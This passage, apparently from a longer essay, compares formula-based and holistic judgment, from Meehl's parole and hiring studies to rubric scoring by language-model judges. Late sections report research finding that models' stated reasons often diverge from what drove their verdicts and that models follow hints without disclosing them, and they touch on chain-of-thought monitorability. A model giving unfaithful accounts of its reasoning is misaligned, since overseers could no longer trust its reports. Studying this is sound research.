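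Even if the six-point loss is real, an incomplete list can be worth using. With these figures, a list would raise average accuracy if it contained the right diagnosis in more than about one case in five. If the true loss were 15 points, that threshold would rise to about two cases in five.

The average doesn't show which patients the omissions harm, though. A list of common causes will tend to fail patients with rare diseases, who may already be the hardest to diagnose. The incomplete list also raised students' confidence by about ten points after adjustment, as much as the complete list did, without making them more accurate. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

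The danger is clearer when an aid suggests a specific wrong answer. Kämmer and colleagues cite research on computer programs that interpret ECGs, in which correct interpretations could help doctors but incorrect ones could make them less accurate than they were unaided. A list of 17 possibilities leaves more room for doubt, especially when users know it may be incomplete. Doctors might trust a hospital's official list more than the students trusted theirs, so an omission could do more harm.

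As a precaution, doctors can write down their own diagnoses before they see the list, so that the list can add to their ideas without limiting them. Bond and colleagues recommend consulting a ready-made list of criteria only at the end for the same reason.

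## Combining scores by formula or in the head

The printed list helped the Berlin students think of the right diagnosis, but it did little to help them choose it from the diagnoses they had written down. To choose well, a doctor has to weigh several findings against each other. Similarly, a manager who has scored an applicant on four criteria must combine the scores, either in their head or with a formula.

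### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a formula or a person predicts better when both have the same information. He limited the question to predictions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. Recht (2025) stresses this limit in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

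One of the earliest comparisons was about parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the type of offense and whether the man had ever held a job. Each man got one point for every factor in his favor, and Burgess predicted success for those with at least ten points. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Recht reports how often each prediction was right:

| | When predicting success | When predicting a violation |
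|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the count produced a prediction for everyone. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarizes the study a little differently, with the psychiatrists slightly more accurate than the count at predicting successes and much less accurate at predicting failures. In both accounts, a count that any clerk could do was competitive with the judgment of trained psychiatrists.

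Grove and Meehl also describe a 1941 study in which psychiatric staff predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The staff put about 45% of the patients in the correct one of five categories, compared with about 81% for a 30-item scale. But many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' own impressions, some as speculative as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The psychiatrists had noticed things that predicted recovery, but combining them on a scale gave more accurate predictions than the staff's own judgment.

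Having more information doesn't necessarily help an expert predict better than a formula. In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted students' grades after reading their test scores, school records, personality and interest inventories and an eight-page form, and then interviewing them. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades made predictions that correlated with men's actual grades at 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the counselors. For women, the correlations were practically equal, at 0.70 for the formula and 0.69 for the counselors.

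### How big the advantage is

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than holistic ones on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and holistic predictions in 6 to 16%.

In an earlier account of the same studies, Grove and Meehl counted a difference as decisive if it was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct predictions, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in eight, and the two were roughly tied in 64.

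In about half of the studies, formulas and experts were about equally accurate, so formulas do not always beat experts. But a tie is a poor result for the experts, who usually cost more and in most of the studies had information that the formula lacked. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature, such as a field or a type of expert, among the eight studies in which experts were more accurate, and found none.

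The judges' training and experience made little difference either. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which fits the earlier warning that impressions from an unstructured interview can dilute better evidence.

The best figures for hiring and admissions come from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues that covers 25 samples from 17 studies. With one partial exception, the formulas used only information that the experts also had. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

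| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest correction | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Many of the formulas had weights fitted to the same people whose outcomes they then "predicted". Such weights partly fit chance, so the formulas' results need a correction. In one sample of only 35 employees, a fitted formula reached a correlation of 0.78, which it would be very unlikely to repeat with new employees. The strictest correction estimates how well a formula would do if an employer applied weights from one sample to the next. A milder one suits an employer who keeps refining the weights as results come in.

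Kuncel and colleagues describe the result for job performance as an improvement of more than 50%, because 0.44 is 57% larger than 0.28. With the strictest correction, the improvement is 43%. Both percentages can make the gain sound larger than it is. By the earlier formula for converting correlations to probabilities, the chance that the higher-rated of two random applicants is the better worker rises from 59% to between 63% and 65%. A manager choosing between two people would not notice that difference, but an employer who hires hundreds would benefit from it.

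For career advancement, the strictest correction removes the formula's entire advantage. In one sample of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings predicted success better than the formula did (0.74 compared with 0.54), although a sample that small can easily produce such a gap by chance.

### Why crude formulas work

Burgess's count did well even though it gave all 21 factors the same weight. Equal weights can't have been ideal, since a long criminal record is surely more predictive than some of the other factors. The psychologist Robyn Dawes became known for showing how often such crude weights work well. Grove and Meehl cite his 1974 work with Bernard Corrigan, which found that even randomly chosen weights perform as well as weights that imitate an expert's judgments.

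Different weightings put people in nearly the same order because good qualities tend to go together. The earlier hiring example added up four criteria in two ways, once with equal weights and once with the ability test and the interview counted double. If the four scores are equally spread out and every pair of criteria correlates at 0.3, the two totals correlate at 0.98 across all applicants. Applicants A and B swapped places only because their totals were so close.

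Equal weights also have an advantage over fitted ones, because nobody has to estimate them. An employer with 35 past hires can't estimate six weights reliably, but can decide that six things matter and add up each applicant's scores on them.

Equal weighting works only if every criterion counts in the right direction and the scores are on comparable scales. A formula that rewards something harmful will do damage. If an employer adds a test score out of 100 to an interview rating out of 5, the test will determine almost the whole result, even though both nominally have the same weight. The usual remedy is to express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Unweighted sums of raw scores did worse than fitted weights in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, and mismatched scales may be part of the reason.

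More surprisingly, a formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg took the ratings of 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test profiles whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from the test scores, without using the true diagnoses. Grove and Meehl report that every clinician's formula matched the diagnoses better than the clinician did.

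A clinician who usually gives an interview twice the weight of a test will sometimes give it three times the weight, perhaps because they are tired or still thinking about the previous applicant. A formula fitted to the clinician's judgments removes this inconsistency by applying their usual weights to every applicant.

### The lens model equation

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes this precise. It pictures a judge who cannot see the outcome directly and has to look at it through several pieces of information, called cues. In the hiring example, the cues are the four scores. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give the equation as

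r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Two linear formulas define the terms. The first is the one that best predicts the outcome from the cues, and the second, like Goldberg's, predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues.

- r is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome.
- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the first formula's predictions. It shows how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
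- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the second formula's predictions. It shows how consistently the judge follows a linear rule.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the judge's usual weights put people in line exactly as the best weights would.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is above zero if the judge departs from the usual rule in the right cases, for example by giving a higher rating to someone who then does better than the cues suggested.

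The equation is an identity, so it holds for any judge in any set of cases. One formula splits the ratings, and the other splits the outcome, into a part predicted from the cues and a remainder uncorrelated with them. The correlation between ratings and outcome is therefore the sum of two terms. The first comes from the predicted parts moving together, and the second comes from the remainders moving together. The square roots appear because, when the target has a standard deviation of 1, a formula that correlates with it at R leaves a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1−R²).

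Suppose a manager has G = 0.8, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.6 and C = 0. The second term is then zero, so the manager's validity is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.34. A formula that imitates the manager applies the same weights with perfect consistency, so Rs drops out and its validity is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The best linear formula would also correct the weights and reach 0.70. Inconsistency therefore lowers this manager's validity by 0.22, and poor weights lower it by another 0.14.

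The manager's insight could make up for inconsistency, but C would have to be about 0.39 for the manager to match the imitating formula. Kuncel and colleagues report that earlier research typically found values at or near zero.

Real gains from replacing judges with their own formulas are usually smaller than in this example. In the 39 comparisons that Kaufmann and Wittmann list for medicine, business, education and psychology, the formula beat the judge 28 times, and the median gain was only 0.04. The gain was 0.17 for psychology graduate students who predicted other students' grades, but experienced polygraph interpreters did slightly better than their formulas. A manager with the same weights but an Rs of 0.9 would gain only 0.06, so replacing a fairly consistent judge should bring a modest gain.

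Researchers often call Rs "consistency", which is misleading. A judge who perfectly follows a complicated rule, such as counting the interview only if the test score is high, will also have a low Rs, because no linear formula can reproduce that rule. If the rule is good, the benefit will show up in C.

### The broken leg and other objections

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, and then someone learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. The formula is now useless. It leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many rare facts, and together they may affect quite a few people.

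Grove and Meehl reply that when an expert and a formula disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right. An expert who was right in most of these cases would therefore be more accurate than the formula overall. Experts seldom are, so they can't usually be right when they disagree with the formula.

But this doesn't show that experts are bad at recognizing broken legs. Suppose an expert disagrees with the formula about 20 people. Four of them do have something like a broken leg, and the expert is right about all four. The other 16 disagreements come from the expert's inconsistency, and the expert is right about five. The expert is right about nine people out of 20 and does worse than the formula, despite a perfect record on the real exceptions. Grove and Meehl concede this possibility, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

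They advise experts to override a formula only on very strong grounds. A hip cast is strong grounds because it is easy to verify and clearly limits mobility, whereas an impression that a candidate "seemed evasive when asked about the last job" is hard to verify and not clearly connected to performance. Kuncel and colleagues suggest writing down the reason for every departure from the formula, so the employer can later check which reasons were good.

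#### Weak opponents

Critics also complain that the studies compared formulas with naive judges who had never learned from their mistakes. In one of Goldberg's experiments, judges received immediate feedback on 861 cases and still did much worse than an equation that added up four test scores with equal weights. Results on feedback are mixed. According to Grove and Meehl, feedback can bring weaker judges closer to better ones but does not make the better ones outperform the formula. In the hiring studies, the judges were familiar with the jobs and organizations, so inexperience does not convincingly explain the formulas' advantage there.

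These studies can't rule out that some expert predicts better than any available formula. That expert would need a record of predictions to prove it, and very few people keep one. An employer who starts keeping such records can also use them to improve the formula.

#### A changing world

Formulas also go out of date. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they stop being useful within years.

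Kuncel and colleagues answer that the main components of jobs such as management have hardly changed in decades. They also say that a formula keeps most of its value when the ideal weights shift, as long as none changes from positive to negative. If a job did change that much, experts could choose new weights for the formula. Grove and Meehl add that experts' judgment can also become outdated, because they too learned from past cases.

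Recht's examples show that formulas lose accuracy, but not that experts lose less. But an expert may hear about a change the day it happens, while a formula stays the same until someone revises it. This reply to Recht is therefore more convincing for management jobs than for a company whose refund policy changed last week. People who use a formula should check it regularly against recent outcomes.

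#### A rigged comparison

Recht's deeper objection is that the comparison is unfair by design. Meehl scored predictions by their average accuracy, and Recht concludes that once everyone agrees to score this way, statistical rules win almost by definition. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A common score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), where lower is better. The best prediction is 30% for each prisoner, which gives an average score of 0.21. If a parole officer instead gives half of them 10% and half 50%, and reoffenders are equally common in both halves, the average score is 0.25.

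Recht's proof correctly explains why a perfect formula can't lose to experts who use the same data, but it doesn't explain why crude formulas so often win. The proof applies to an ideal formula that uses the known rate for every kind of person. Burgess's count didn't use such rates, and the scale that beat staff at predicting the results of electroshock used weights that someone had assigned by judgment. The proof also requires that people with identical data get identical predictions, but many of the experts in these studies had additional information.

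Another part of the objection holds, because someone has to decide what counts as a good result before a formula can predict it, and a parole decision or hospital admission may have benefits that nobody recorded. A person affected by the decision may also care little about how well the rule works on average. These are good reasons to consider more than the prediction when deciding, but they do little to justify making the prediction itself in the head rather than by formula.

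### Merging a model judge's scores

Once a model judge has scored the criteria, the developer needs a rule for merging the scores. The simplest is to count the passes. Many developers add weights, and *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research agents, uses the standard formula

s = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the report passes criterion i and 0 if it fails, and wᵢ is the weight that an annotator gave that criterion. Dividing by the sum of the weights puts every task on the same scale from 0 to 1, however many criteria it has.

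*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains a weakness of weighted sums: an answer can fail a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones. For example, a user describes crushing chest pain. The critical criterion, telling the user to call an ambulance, has a weight of 5. Five easier criteria, such as plain language and a calm tone, have a weight of 2 each. Answer A meets all the easier criteria but never mentions an ambulance, and it scores 10. Answer B tells the user to call an ambulance and meets two of the easier criteria, and it scores 9.

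| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Count of passes | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed weights | 67% | 60% |
| Fixed weights, ambulance must pass | 0% | 60% |

Under a must-pass rule, an answer that fails the critical criterion gets no points. A milder version groups several criteria and awards their points only if the answer meets all of them. Developers can also give harmful behavior a negative weight, so that an answer loses points for recommending a dangerous home remedy.

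Must-pass rules make a judge's mistakes matter more. If a rubric has six must-pass criteria and the judge wrongly fails flawless answers on each one 5% of the time, independently, about a quarter of flawless answers will fail. So it makes sense to keep these rules for the few criteria that are both critical and easy to check.

Adding up scores also assumes that each criterion is meaningful on its own. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes the usual sum for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist. An answer that gives the wrong diagnosis, for example, should earn few points, if any, for explaining how to treat that condition. The paper's proposed method accounts for such dependencies between criteria before calculating the total.

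Criteria with equal weights can still count unequally, as when an employer adds a test score out of 100 to a rating out of 5. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem when a judge returns graded scores. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to answers that meet the first criterion and 0.1 to those that don't, but gives 0.6 and 0.4 on the second. The judge has separated good answers from bad correctly on both criteria, but the first counts four times as much as the second. The paper's remedy is to transform each score before adding it. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid the problem, but they don't show how sure the judge was.

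Developers can learn a rule for combining scores from human ratings instead of choosing one themselves. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) describes LLM-Rubric, which learns to turn scores on several dimensions into calibrated predictions of human ratings. Calibrated means that if the system predicts an average rating of 4 for a group of answers, people's ratings of those answers average about 4. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) proposes learning how to merge the scores of several model judges, each with its own rubric-style instructions. The training ratings come from language models playing different kinds of people, so a good fit would not guarantee agreement with real people.

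Like a fitted hiring formula, a rule learned from few human ratings will partly fit chance patterns in those ratings. Counting the criteria passed may be safer.

The choice of weights may matter little for model judges too. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and each judge's verdicts on them fixed and tried four ways of weighting the criteria. Two of these combined the scores in stages, following a hierarchy of criteria. Across the four, one judge picked the better answer in 72.2 to 73.2% of pairs and the other in 71.3 to 73.3%. The most elaborate scheme was slightly worse than the simplest for both judges. This is roughly what Dawes would have predicted. But all four schemes are forms of weighted averaging, so the result does not show whether a must-pass rule would have made a difference.

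### A formula against the model's own verdict

Applied to model judges, Meehl's question is whether a formula combines the scores better than the judge does. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues came close to testing this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, with criteria labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (an error to avoid).

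Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways of scoring answers against a rubric to train language models. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula combined the results, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric, including these labels, and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The model trained on the single ratings did best overall. The researchers consider the formula easier to interpret but brittle, and say its weights are hard to tune.

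This result seems to contradict the research on people, but the experiment changed two steps at once. The formula combined scores from separate checks, while the single rating involved no separate scores. The researchers also picked the weights by hand, which let four optional criteria outweigh an essential one. Finally, they compared the quality of the trained models, which depends on more than how accurately the judge ranked the answers.

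A cleaner test would combine the same verdicts both ways. The judge would first give a verdict on every criterion. A formula would then combine those verdicts, and the judge would separately give an overall rating with the same verdicts in its prompt. The better method would be the one that agreed more often with people's choices.

The formula's advantage may be smaller for model judges than in hiring. Experts who predicted parole violations or college grades were checked against facts. A model judge is often checked against a person's overall preference, and that person may also have let one terrible flaw outweigh everything else. A judge that reacts the same way will match the person better than a weighted sum can. In lens model terms, its C will be above zero. Consistent with this, Kaufmann and Wittmann found that replacing human judges with formulas worked better when the outcome was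 objective than when it was someone's opinion.

The repeated runs described earlier showed that model judges are not perfectly consistent either, so using a formula can still reduce inconsistency. Any errors in the verdicts on individual criteria carry over into the combined score, but the formula adds no new ones.

A weighted sum also produces fewer ties than an overall rating. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge will give many answers the same rating, which doesn't help a developer who needs to know which answer is better. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), a report on a contest between automatic judges, describes a team that identified ties as a major source of error for holistic judges. The team's system scored about twenty criteria per question separately and combined the scores with fixed weights, which left no ties. A developer who prefers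 the judge's overall rating can still use a weighted sum to break ties.

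## Whether the verdict follows the written criteria

A formula guarantees that the chosen weights are applied, but a judge who combines scores mentally may not follow them. The manager in the hiring example could write down that the ability test matters most and then keep choosing the applicants who interview best. The written criteria would then make these decisions look better justified without changing them.

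### Capturing a judge's policy

To find out which criteria a judge actually uses, researchers can study many of the judge's verdicts instead of relying on what the judge says. Psychologists call this policy capturing. In comments published by the Brunswik Society (2022), Joe Ward traces the term to informal talks with two colleagues at a US Air Force personnel laboratory. They wanted to use regression, which fits a formula to data, to "mathematically capture a policy".

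With the hiring manager, it would work like this:

1. Write a hundred fictional applicants whose scores on the four criteria vary independently of each other.
2. Have the manager give each applicant an overall rating.
3. Fit a linear formula to the ratings, as Goldberg did for the clinicians. The coefficient for the interview shows how much the rating rises when the interview score goes up by one point and the other scores stay the same.
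4. Ask the manager to divide 100 points among the criteria by importance, and compare the answer with each coefficient's share of the total.

Suppose the manager gives the ability test 40 points and the other three criteria 20 each, but the fitted coefficients are 0.2 for the test, 0.6 for the interview and 0.1 for each of the other two. The interview then has 60% of the actual weight, three times what the manager stated, and the test has 20%, half of what the manager stated.

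The scores have to vary independently because good qualities tend to go together in real applications. If everyone who does well on the test also interviews well, you can't tell from the ratings which of the two impressed the manager.

### What people know about their own weights

In *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the several hundred studies done by 1971 on how people use information in judgments, many of which used regression. People's accounts of their own decisions tend to be more consistent and sophisticated than their choices, and often don't reproduce those choices. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson discussed a possible reason that several cognitive psychologists had proposed: people may have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, only to the results.

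Later researchers questioned whether such comparisons measure self-insight. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that they involve two reconstructions, the statistician's, inferred from the verdicts, and the judge's own description. If the two don't match, the statistician's may be the wrong one. For example, a manager might count the interview only if the test score is high. Fixed weights can't reproduce that rule, so the manager will seem to lack insight even after describing the rule accurately. Many mental health practitioners choose rules of this kind to describe their own triage decisions.

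People may also recognize their policy more easily than they can describe it. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports an experiment in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included other doctors' policies. They identified the policies they had stated no better than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. This could mean the fitted policies felt like their own, or that the doctors did not know their stated policies well either.

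An employer does not need to settle this debate. If the stated weights don't reproduce the manager's ratings, they are a poor description of how the company hires, whether the manager lacks insight or follows a more complicated rule.

### Fitted weights in models

Policy capturing is much easier with a language model than with people, who tire when rating thousands of cases. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that a large European freelance marketplace uses. They created 10,800 fictional software developers and paired each with 16 project descriptions. For each of the 172,800 pairs, the model rated the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale.

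| Difference from the ideal candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic name | Close to 0 |

A formula that simply added up such effects explained 90% of the variance in the scores, and a far more flexible statistical model explained only 93%. The prompt asked for a single overall rating, but the language model behaved almost as if it were adding up points.

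The fitted weights also showed how the model interpreted "daily rate" as a criterion. The projects offered €400 a day, and the model marked down developers who asked for less as well as those who asked for more. One of its explanations was that a low rate may indicate limited experience. A client who listed this criterion might have wanted the cheaper developer.

Names had almost no effect on average, but they slightly changed the weights of other factors. Too little experience lowered scores by 0.07 points less for men with Arabic names than for men with European names, while having no reputation lowered them by 0.07 points more. These differences are small compared with the main penalties. Skills and sociodemographic characteristics also counted for more when the model ranked candidates side by side, so a policy captured with one format may not hold for another.

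Hoffmann and colleagues did not ask the model what its weights were. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reason a model gave as most important with the weights implied by its choices. In one set of problems, models chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, then named the attribute that mattered most. Other problems involved public policies and software. For each model and theme, the researchers fitted a formula to the model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones.

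The formulas predicted 80% of the new choices, but the model named the attribute that contributed most to the prediction only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed similar amounts. In the quarter of cases where the top two were closest, the model named an attribute other than the top one 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where one attribute stood out most clearly.

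The researchers also tested which attribute had more effect on the model's choice when the formula and the model's stated reason pointed to different ones. In 314 such cases, removing the formula's attribute from the problem changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36% of the time. The attribute the model named therefore often mattered, but less often than the one the formula identified.

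Reasoning before answering seemed to help. It brought stated and fitted priorities closer together on all three themes for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. The match got worse for the fourth model, Ministral, but testing it with reasoning required switching to a separately trained version. All four models are small, and larger ones may report their own priorities more accurately.

Mismatches are more worrying when they involve something that should not count at all. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) fitted weights to models' credit decisions and found that, on average, personal status and sex received 8% of the weight and being a foreign worker received 11%. The models' stated importance for these attributes differed from the fitted weights. Sex may therefore still have affected a decision even if it was left off the list of criteria or the judge said it did not matter.

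### Requirements that work like bonuses

A résumé audit from November 2026 shows that a model can respond to every criterion without treating any as a requirement. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) started with résumés that had exactly the required qualifications for 14 jobs. They removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, and had four open models judge each version 20 times.

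For a backend software engineer, the required skills were building REST APIs (interfaces that let programs exchange data), SQL and automated testing. MiniMax-M3 gave these results:

| Résumé | Mean score out of 100 | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| All required qualifications | 72.0 | Every time |
| Three required ones removed | 59.5 | Every time |
| Three preferred ones added | 81.2 | Every time |

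The scores moved in the right direction, but losing three required qualifications lowered them by 12.5 points, not much more than the 9.2 points gained from three optional ones. The model seems to have treated a required qualification as a somewhat larger bonus rather than as a requirement.

This is one model and one job, but MiniMax-M3's low cutoff probably explains the shortlisting. Across all the jobs, the score cutoff that best matched its yes-or-no decisions was 53, so an applicant with 59.5 would pass. The best cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B was 73. An employer who lets the model decide what a missing requirement means will get different answers from different models.

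Roy and colleagues also had the models mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected the added preferred qualifications. They were worse at detecting that required ones were missing, with rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The judges of security reports had the same difficulty with omissions.

When the models compared two résumés, the order also affected which one they picked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

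### Judges with the right rubric

On RubricBench, the collection of hard answer pairs described earlier, judges' accuracy levels off at about 85% even when they use human-written rubrics. Some of the remaining errors come from pairs on which reasonable people disagree. In other cases, the judge misapplied the rubric, and Zhang and colleagues could see where in its written reasoning.

A user wanted code that spaces planets apart, and the rubric required a complete replacement for an existing function. Answer A provided one, but Answer B offered only a patch and a separate alternative. The judge noted that B failed this requirement but still chose B because it explained the problem better.

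**Re-weighting the criteria.** Another rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay. One answer was a screenplay about a fictional quarterback. The other was not a screenplay, and it named a real quarterback but placed him in college football. The judge noted that both failed the NFL requirement, then chose the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria.

**Inventing a criterion.** Two answers about drinking water met every item in the rubric. The judge broke the tie by deciding that answer B was slightly better aligned with "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric did not mention.

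One answer to the request to convert every SQL query attempted the conversion, but its code would not compile. The other compiled but had only comments where the conversion should have been. The judge named compiling as the central criterion and chose the second answer instead of rejecting both, although neither completed the task.

Zhang and colleagues do not count how often each failure occurs, so these cases show what can go wrong but not which problem to fix first.

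A much larger experiment suggests that weighting is a common source of disagreement. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 model judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and correctness. After excluding two judges that were heavily influenced by the order of the answers, they found that pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, but all found the second plan more specific and nearly all found the first more insightful.

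The researchers then fitted weights to each judge's overall choices. Each judge's weights were stable across the two halves of the data, but they differed between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

To see whether a rubric can change this, Cao and colleagues picked the six attributes that best predicted the preferred answers in each collection. They either listed these as criteria in the prompt or used fitted weights to combine the judge's separate verdicts on them. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the reference.

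| Judge | No rubric | Six criteria in a rubric | Same six with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 |

The rubric helped every judge, but the formula's weights helped three of them more. The formula had an advantage because its weights came from about 35,000 labeled pairs, while the rubric only named the criteria. A rubric that also stated the weights might have done better.

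The rubric moved the fitted weights of three of the four judges closer to those that best predicted the reference. It moved Qwen3.5-4B's weights further away, even though accuracy rose. Naming a criterion therefore changes its weight, but the rubric's author does not control how.

### Changing the words or the meaning

A verdict that follows the written criteria should stay the same when someone rephrases them and change when someone reverses them, but model judges often fail both tests.

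*JudgeSense* (2026) measured how rewording the prompt affected 25 judges on four tasks. Because judges can contradict themselves even when the prompt stays the same, it compared each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement across repeats of the same prompt. Rewording lowered agreement on every task, by 0.181 on the one with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. This is another reason to be careful with scales from 1 to 5. In a small test on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two equivalent prompts sometimes produced different majority verdicts over 20 trials.

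The way a rubric is presented also affects scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a rubric in its original form, with the criteria in reverse order, and reworded. Scores shifted more for methods that used the rubric text directly than for one that first translated it into a fixed scoring specification. That method also adjusted the scores afterwards, so the specification may not account for all of the difference.

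This instability can warn that a verdict may be wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) combine a panel's sensitivity to changes in the rubric or the answer order with two measures of uncertainty and disagreement. On LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, the panel's majority was wrong on 37% of items overall but on 24% of the half that looked safest by this combined measure. With the best of the simpler measures, the figure was 27%, so the extra work brought a modest improvement.

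Reversing a criterion is a more demanding test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 health conversations and had a model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. With the conversation and answer unchanged, the verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in 17% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32% for answers written by LLaMA.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. An answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin", so the verdict should stay the same when the criterion is reversed. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but a small, old model, Mistral-7B, wrote them. Even so, flip rates this low suggest that the verdict often depended on something other than the criterion, such as the general quality of the answer.

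### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

The mistake of the judge that chose the incomplete planet code was easy to find because the judge wrote in its reasoning that the answer failed. A judge can also write reasoning that fits the rubric but had little to do with the verdict. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

In one common test, the prompt includes a hint pointing to a particular answer. According to the research summarized in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models often follow such hints without mentioning them, and they sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. But the written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

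*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that written reasoning influences a model's answer more on problems that take more computation and in models trained specifically to reason. Larger models without that training tend to answer without relying on the reasoning they write, so model size is a poor guide to whether the answer follows the reasoning. If this carries over to judging, a model's written reasons should influence its verdict more when it checks a long calculation than when it picks the more engaging of two stories.

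Developers can test this on their own judge. *Position* (2026) describes a method of changing the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. If the judge's written reason for rejecting an answer is that it did not ask for the interest rate, the developer can add that question and run the judge again. If the answer still loses, and the written reason is now different, the first reason probably did not decide the verdict.

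The information AI developers publish is little help in choosing a judge with faithful reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include such results in its safety framework reports. Companies can still be compared, because outside researchers have tested 18 leading models.

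### What a fixed rule would prevent

Many of these failures happen when the judge moves from individual criteria to an overall verdict, a step that a developer can do with a formula instead.

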